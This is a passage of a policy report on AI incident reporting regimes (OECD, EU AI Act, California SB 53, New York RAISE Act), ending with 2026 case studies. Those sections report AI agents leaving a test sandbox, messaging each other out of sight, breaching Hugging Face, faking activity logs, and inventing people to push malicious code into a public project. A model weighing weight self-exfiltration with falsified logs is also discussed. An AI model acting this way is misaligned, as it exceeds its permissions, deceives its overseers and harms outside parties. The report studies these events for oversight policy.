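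There is no field for some facts that matter for deviation. If B had promised its competitors to keep the agent offline until outside testers had finished, that promise would appear only if B chose to mention it in the description. One of the answers on how the system relates to the incident is "failure to comply with legal frameworks", but a voluntary agreement between companies is not a legal framework. The choices for breadth of deployment start with a pilot project, so B would have to enter its unreleased agent under "other".

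### Counting incidents from the news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes its cases from news articles, so nobody has to fill in this form for it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes the process. A news intelligence platform groups articles that seem to concern the same AI-related event, and language models then classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. The system processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may record a follow-up article published a week later as a second incident.

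A case reaches the monitor only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI played a part, keeps a record and tells someone whose account ends up in the news. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can go through all these steps in an afternoon. The researchers contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. The people affected may be unable to afford to sue, no journalist may write about it, and the lender may eventually replace the model before anyone identifies the problem. Incidents inside AI companies are also hard to find this way, since often only the company knows about them. Perset and colleagues announced that the monitor would later accept reports from the public, which would also test the new form, but the 2026 paper still describes news articles as the monitor's source.

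The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit news articles, legal filings, academic papers and social media posts, and on human editors to decide what to include. The database counts both harm and near harm, including harm that is only alleged. By the first half of 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most had come across an article and sent it in.

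The database and the OECD's monitor can count the ferry incident differently. If one newspaper reported the deleted bookings on 6 May and another named Developer B on 20 May, the database's editors would probably put both articles under one incident, while the monitor might record two. If the ferry company's staff had stopped the agent before it deleted anything, the database would still count an incident, while the monitor would count only a hazard. The monitor also sometimes picks up stories about trends, so a magazine article about agents that escape from their tests could add another entry. If the ferry company kept quiet, probably neither would record the incident.

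In the first half of 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monitor's higher incident count doesn't mean that the OECD had found six times as many harmful events. The researchers searched both sources for cases of chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. The monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. The database returned two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but a couple of those 12 summarised groups of cases, and an automated count of the people or conversations behind them ranged from 10,014 to 110,025.

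Both sources suggest that the problem was growing. The researchers also used company figures and surveys to estimate that the number of harmful conversations of this kind rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which people sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to a third. These estimates are rough because they apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, but the difference between the number of incidents and the rate matters for any authority that wants to compare developers. If developer A has three times as many users as developer B and equally good safeguards, A will have about three times as many incidents, and penalties based on the raw count would punish it for having more users.

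### Seven choices behind a reporting system

A form is only one part of a reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine American industries where accidents can kill people, including nuclear power, pesticides, dams and healthcare, and identifies seven choices that designers of such a system must make. The last column of the table applies them to the OECD framework.

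| Design choice | Options in Wei and Heim | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Mainly learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, companies, employees, third parties, governments | Anyone can submit; the OECD's monitor or a national authority can receive |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights; security if one of the listed harms results or could result |
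| How far the risk has developed | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm | Harm and hazards, with near misses among the hazards |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary, unless a country makes it mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Not anonymous: name of employer or group, role and email address required |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing; each country decides on the rest |

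Wei and Heim found that incident reporting systems are rarely designed for both learning and accountability, because penalties discourage voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems, such as a voluntary one for companies to share information and another in which citizens' complaints can lead to audits.

Who can submit reports affects which AI incidents come to light. In one emergency room study that Wei and Heim cite, healthcare staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and hospital risk managers found others. American pesticide reporting draws on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several federal agencies, because a pesticide can harm people far from the farm. An AI model also passes between many parties, and B's ferry incident would stay hidden if only developers could report.

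The requirement in the anonymity row may be a weakness. An engineer at B who wants to report the incident against management's wishes has to give an employer and an email address. The framework mostly defines what data a report contains and doesn't settle who may see these details.

Wei and Heim doubt that independent databases are enough on their own. These databases often lack the technical information needed to learn from a failure, and most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society rather than AI companies or governments. Eight of the nine industries they studied also have other reporting systems. They cite an American directory of dam incidents as a database that works better, with contributions from federal programmes, professional organisations and dam engineers.

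### The Hiroshima questionnaire

Another voluntary OECD scheme has had more success in getting AI companies to take part, perhaps because it demands less of them. In 2023 the G7 agreed the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD then created a questionnaire on how companies apply it. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the questions cover how a developer identifies risks, protects its information, governs itself, labels AI-generated content and researches safety, among other things. The OECD publishes the answers online and encourages companies to update them every year. It tested the questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies promised to join the first round in April 2025.

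A developer that doesn't answer breaks no law and loses no access. It is left off the OECD's list of participants, but the OECD says that being listed is not an endorsement or a certificate, so customers have little reason to require developers to be listed.

Missing answers to the questionnaire are easy to notice, because there are few developers of the most advanced models and anyone can check which of them have answered. The same check doesn't work for incident reports, because a developer that files none may have had no incidents or may have hidden some. However, the questionnaire answers describe procedures, so B could accurately describe its excellent process for handling incidents without mentioning the ferry company.

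### Wong's proposal

On 24 September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, argued that countries with different rules could still prevent reckless competition by finding common ground on evaluation, incident reporting and communication (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Three days earlier, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and leaders of about twenty other governments had endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which called for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". Its first signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya and the European Commission, but neither the United States nor China.

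In October, Wong proposed a global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten the requirements on them (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). The next day, at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore, governments privately asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report more quickly when someone uses AI for a cyberattack, according to Ng (2026) in *Singapore International Cyber Week*.

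Wong made a more modest proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for the European Commission and 22 countries. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he argued that governments learn most of what they know about the safety of frontier models from the companies that develop them, yet the businesses and public bodies that use the models also see serious failures and near misses. He added that existing laws may not require anyone to report these, and cited aviation's study of near misses as an example to follow.

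Interested countries would first agree on incident categories and the information to share. They would then look for a secure way to collect and exchange it. The aim would be to "test what works, identify the practical difficulties, and build confidence" before anyone considered a wider scheme. Wong also wanted small groups of countries from different regions to lead the work and build on existing efforts. The OECD's form would be an obvious starting point, though the countries would probably want to make the date and the model's name mandatory.

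Participation would be voluntary, and Wong said that the exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). These terms will make it easier for countries to join, but they also give companies and governments a respectable reason to withhold the details that would identify a model.

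Norway and Finland announced that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion. They set no timetable, and EconoTimes noted that their joint statement did not say whether anyone had accepted the pilot. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities, Warns of ‘Real Risks’* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting in Paris on 9 November supported faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents. Six governments and ten companies signed a declaration there and described results on incident reporting as urgent. The signatories listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) include Norway, Finland, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Singapore. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

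### Detection without a duty to report

Where no law requires a report, the penalty for concealment in the reporting dilemma (K) is close to zero, so a company that weighs only its own losses won't report. A shared form saves some staff time, which slightly lowers the cost of reporting (R), but an embarrassing report would still harm the company. Companies that report anyway will do so because they want to help others or to be seen helping.

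Reports from users could reveal more. Suppose B's agent damages one company, the company files a report 20% of the time, and half of such reports name the model. There is then a 10% chance that B's role comes to light. If the agent damages five companies that decide independently whether to report, the chance rises to 41%, or to 67% if every report names the model. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a shared format helps most when a failure affects many users, perhaps in several countries, and that the choice of mandatory fields matters a lot.

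This still doesn't punish anyone, but if B also sells in a country that penalises concealment, a report from a ferry company in Singapore could expose what B hid from that country's regulator. With R at 1 and K at 4, as before, B's expected loss from hiding the incident is 0.4 when the chance of discovery is 10% and about 1.6 when it is 41%, so B does better to report in the second case. A voluntary scheme can therefore strengthen a duty in another country. The countries in Singapore's pilot would have to decide whether regulators may use the reports as evidence. Developers will probably contribute less if this is allowed, but if it isn't, the pilot could teach everyone about failures without increasing the expected loss from deviating.

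Reporting may also have a smaller effect on trust. If B voluntarily reports an incident that makes it look bad, A has some reason to think that B isn't hiding everything. In an assurance game, that little extra confidence can be enough for A to keep the rule. But B could exploit this by reporting only its minor incidents.

None of this helps with failures that no outsider sees. If B's testers stop the agent before it reaches the ferry company, only B knows how close it came, and B has little reason to tell anyone if the form is voluntary.

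## What must be reported in the European Union, California and New York

Some governments already require AI developers to report certain incidents. The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties, one for high-risk systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require a report only after someone has suffered harm, so a developer may not have to report an alarming failure that harmed no one.

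### High-risk systems in the EU

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its mistakes could seriously affect people's safety or rights, as with systems that sort job applications, score borrowers or form part of a medical device. The provider of such a system must report any "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of harm that the term covers: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

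The provider must report as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident, or probably did. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a deadline of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach that harms people in several member states. A provider that doesn't have all the facts can file an incomplete report first. It must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

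The report goes to the product safety regulator (the "market surveillance authority") in the country where the incident happened. That regulator has seven days to act, and national authorities must immediately notify the European Commission. Member states set the penalties.

Little of this has any practical effect yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted the "Digital Omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. It postpones the main rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

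Article 73 isn't in the postponed part of the Act, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) notes that the new law changes only the dates it specifically addresses. Formally, the duty to report therefore began on 2 August 2026, at least for uses such as hiring and credit. But the postponed part includes the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so an authority would probably struggle to enforce the duty before December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced the draft almost two months after the Act's deadline for the guidance.

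The Omnibus also transfers supervision of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines from national authorities to the Commission. It moves AI in machinery to the EU's machinery law, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add matching incident duties to that law.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The second duty matters more for frontier developers because it applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such risk. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible remedies. They must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

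The Omnibus didn't postpone this duty, which has applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or access to a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act requires reports "without undue delay", while the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists a two-day limit for incidents that affect critical infrastructure and a requirement that developers keep their reports for at least five years. The Code's safety chapter allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the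 theft of a model, ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories may also have to review their safety frameworks after a near miss.

The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make honest reporting a little less costly.

### California

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, lists four kinds:

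- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

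A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have either given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no actual harm.

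In the previous section's example, Developer B's agent used a stolen password to delete a ferry company's bookings. B wouldn't have to report that in California, because nobody was injured, the loss was tiny by the law's standards, and the agent deceived the ferry company's login system rather than B.

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

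The form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Making the date compulsory improves on the OECD's form, but the law doesn't explicitly require the model's name.

These reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests, but the state may share them with its legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary every year. Confidentiality makes reporting less embarrassing, but developers won't find out whether others are reporting honestly, so the reports do little to build trust among them.

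Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under this law.

The same penalty applies when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. If B's framework promises outside tests before release, skipping them would expose B to that penalty as well as break its promise to competitors. B can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so A would at least find out.

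California's threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less. An incident involving one of them may therefore not be reportable in California, even if the model was among the best in the world. SB 53, the California law, encourages but doesn't require reports about models below the threshold. The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition that sets the threshold.

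### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite much of it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version followed on 27 March 2026. An earlier draft had tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. It also copies California's computing and $500 million revenue thresholds, four-item form and 24-hour rule. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states also require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

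| | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations (presumption) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
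| Recipient | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's 72-hour deadline is the most obvious difference. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion.

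A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the new office's costs. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, and a developer that hides an incident doesn't lose the right to operate. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, while California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to widen its definition.

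The size of the fines matters in the reporting dilemma because a company reports only if reporting costs less than the expected penalty for concealment. Suppose a report would cost Developer B $3 million in legal work and extra scrutiny, and B weighs this cost only against the fines. California's $1 million fine is too small to make B report, even if discovery is certain. If B has a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million, so B does better by reporting if the chance of discovery exceeds 1%. The Commission may impose much less than the maximum.

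### Stolen weights with no known injury

California's SB 53 requires the theft of a model's weights to be reported to the state only if it results in death or bodily injury. Sidhu and colleagues give this version, and a committee analysis by the California State Assembly has the same wording. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) also includes property damage. That broader wording appears in the part of the statute that protects whistleblowers, where it helps define which employees are protected.

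Suppose Developer B is a large company that has signed the EU's Code, and its best model is above every computing threshold. On 1 February 2027, B discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights. B knows of no injuries.

| Rule | Must B report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | A model on its own isn't a high-risk system, and none of the four harms has occurred |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Yes, to the AI Office by 6 February | The Code lists theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach |
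| California | No | Nobody has died or been injured |
| New York | No | Same definition as California |

If B hadn't signed the Code, the answer in the EU would be less clear. The Act's own definition requires harm, and B could say there was none. The AI Office could reply that losing a model worth billions is serious harm to property.

The American 24-hour rule doesn't help either. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and the theft becomes one only after someone gets hurt. Read literally, the rule would let B not report the theft even if B expected the thieves to attack a hospital the next day.

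In both states, B still may not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so boasting about its security would be legally risky. In California, B also may not retaliate against an employee responsible for such risks who tells the attorney general about the theft, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it creates a specific and substantial danger to the public.

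If B learns on 20 March that someone used the stolen model to injure a person, it must report to New York by 23 March and to California by 4 April. But B may never find out, because the thieves would run the model on their own computers.

The answer could also change if the model itself, rather than a thief, copied its weights to an outside server and falsified the logs to hide this from B. That could be the fourth kind of incident, which B would have to report in both states even without any injury. A stolen copy held by a hostile government might be just as dangerous.

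### Ten incidents put to the test

Gomez and colleagues examined this kind of gap more systematically. They designed a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response, then applied it to ten cases. It has eight criteria:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Does the incident call for immediate action even without confirmed harm? Help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights and loss of control all do.
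4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What type of harm occurred, and was it severe?
6. Does containing it require several countries to act?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Each case has one of three outcomes. "Escalate" calls for international coordination, "alert" calls for sharing information or offering support, and "discard" calls for no international response.

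| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
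| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate |
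| A pro-Kremlin network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the Chinese hacking campaign. The Grok images and the psychological harm were harder to assess. Each image or conversation looked too minor to escalate on its own, and both cases passed only because criterion 4 grouped the individual images and conversations together. Neither case then reached the severity threshold in any category of harm, although both scored just below it in several. The decision to escalate them therefore seems to have rested partly on the assessors' judgement.

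The cases test the researchers' own procedure, so the results don't show what share of incidents the EU or California would miss. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that ten cases can't represent every type of risk and that other assessors might have reached different results. Their analysis of the laws is probably more useful. It identifies four features that cause authorities to miss incidents.

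Rules that require a report only after harm has occurred can miss the theft of a model's weights. The developer knows about the theft but doesn't see what happens afterwards, and a victim may not know which model caused the harm. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem for some diseases. For example, a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 tells developers to combine related incidents, so developers can judge each one alone. A single false image may do only modest damage, but Grok's users made enormous numbers of them.

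A developer can't easily tell from its logs whether its system has breached a law that protects fundamental rights. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but so high that an incident causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both.

OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT. Continuous harm like this has no start date and no single incident to report. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would report an abnormal rise in the rate of harm.

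Such a rule would first need common measurements. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000. These measures overlap, but their results can't be added or compared, so without a common measure each company would in effect choose its own baseline.

### How banks add incidents together

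The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues list several thresholds that help to decide whether an incident is major, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, at least two member states affected, and more than €100,000 in losses.

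Suppose a faulty update makes a bank's AI agent send payments to the wrong accounts six times in two months, costing €20,000 each time. Each incident is far below the financial threshold, but their combined cost of €120,000 exceeds it.

Suppose that a flaw causes Developer B's model to carry out twelve separate cyberattacks, each doing $100 million in damage and injuring no one. The total is $1.2 billion, but SB 53 counts damage from "a single incident", so B could argue that it has nothing to report. A regulator might answer that the twelve attacks were one incident. SB 53 doesn't specify how to decide, whereas DORA uses the root cause, which a company can often establish from its own records.

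Adding incidents together also makes it harder for a developer to depart from safe practice unnoticed. A developer that skips safety tests, for example, may cause many small failures before a large one, and a rule like DORA's would bring the small ones to an authority's attention sooner. Such a rule works best when one company holds all the records. If B's model fails at twelve different customers, someone has to collect their reports and notice the common cause.

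### What one authority accepts from another

California and New York come closest to interoperability. Because their definitions and forms match, a developer could write one report and send it to both offices within 72 hours. But New York copied California's wording, including the gap for stolen weights, instead of referring to California's law. A later change in one state therefore won't carry over to the other. The two offices may also disagree about what counts as a "materially increased" risk.

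Both states can also accept a federal system in place of their own. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document has incident reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, the state office may designate it as a substitute. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the federal rules then complies with the state's reporting duty, and breaking the federal rules counts as breaking state law. This is close to mutual recognition, except that the federal government does not recognise the states' rules in return.

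New York requires developers that use this option to send the state a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so it could end up knowing less about incidents than it does now.

Neither California nor New York can designate foreign rules in this way, so a developer that reports an incident to the AI Office must report it separately to California. The AI Act also reduces duplicate reporting, but only within Europe. If a provider of certain high-risk systems already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers might benefit from this, but reporting under American law doesn't reduce what it must report in Europe.

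The laws also contain few provisions for passing reports across the Atlantic. SB 53 doesn't list any foreign authority among those that may receive a report. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include the AI Office, although the law doesn't name it. In the other direction, Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU.

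In the stolen weights case, the AI Office would know about the theft by 6 February, but California might not, even though B's headquarters and the investigation could both be there. If California never sees the European report, it can't compare reports to find out what B has hidden.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override, or pre-empt, both state laws with a federal one. SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law validly pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. New York's legislature finished its amendments three months after the order.

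The effect of pre-emption on incident reporting depends on what replaces the state laws. A single federal duty with a broader definition and larger fines would be simpler for developers and could close the gap for stolen weights. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal duty, the already small penalty for concealing incidents in the United States would disappear. Developers that sell in Europe would still have to report to the AI Office, but those that sell only in America could keep their incidents secret.

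## The 2026 agent incidents: how reporting worked in practice

The reporting laws had their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the evaluation. Other incidents soon became known at other developers and at a British government institute. They caused no known injuries, so the decision to disclose them rested mostly with the organisations responsible.

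### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment without its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. A research model that the company never intended to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a more restricted form, played a smaller part. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
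|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission and leave each other messages on an internal software service | An OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test take control of the service, and a monitoring tool flags unusual activity | On-call staff trace the activity to the test and advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The service crashes; OpenAI finds the takeover, makes repairs and resumes testing | OpenAI; the service's maker learns of the software flaw |
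| 8–13 July | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face, where they copy four private code collections | Hugging Face detects an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not who did it |
| 19–20 July | A separate alarm leads OpenAI to evidence of its agents' role | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
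| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public |

For several days, Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found one of OpenAI's server names. These technical details let the two companies work out that they were investigating the same event. The ferry company and Developer B left details of this kind out of their reports.

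OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings well before that, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even after the crash in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents were cooperating through messages. The company now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the models had behaved. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000 (METR, 2026). OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco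 news site. They could therefore establish that around 1,200 agents had found the messages and 700 had joined the attack, but not whether managers should have stopped it.

California's attorney general has since announced his own investigation. Members of Congress have also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

### Below the threshold in California, reported in Europe

On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires actual harm in every category of incident except models deceiving their developer. That category might have applied, since Mission Local reports that METR found agents had faked parts of their activity logs. However, the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped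 Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

That exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, so it may not apply to this one, which OpenAI designed to measure hacking. A stricter official might have argued that the breach still counted, but would have had to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED points out that no similar rule requires public disclosure by the developer whose model did the hacking. Federal computer crime law is also hard to apply because it requires proof that the attacker gained access intentionally. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that when an AI system acts by itself, there is no clear person to hold responsible.

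OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, although it could have argued that it had no duty to because nobody had died and the agents had not disrupted critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives another possible defence, that the AI Act's duty applies to models on the market and OpenAI never released the research model. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol weakens that defence. OpenAI had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

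The AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Although the scope of the European reporting duty was uncertain, it gave officials a document to question and a reason to ask for more. California's officials had to rely on what OpenAI and its chosen investigators published.

The law probably explains the notice to Brussels better than it explains the public announcement. By 21 July, Hugging Face had already gone to the police and had one of OpenAI's server names in its evidence, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI whatever the law required.

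### Nineteen actions in ten test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident a week later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise the institute ran 122 times with seven models. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

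In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents did not need to escape from anything. Some also received faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete legitimately, but others misbehaved when the task was solvable.

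Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent, so an official could reasonably count one incident, ten if counting runs, or 19 if counting actions.

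The reporting duties in California and the EU apply to developers, not government testers, so they do not explain why AISI went public. AISI says it wanted others to learn from the episode. It also had a reputation to protect, since an institute that judges other organisations' safety would look much worse if someone else exposed the incident. This was a real possibility because the malicious code had been publicly visible. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had approached.

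### Twenty visa applications

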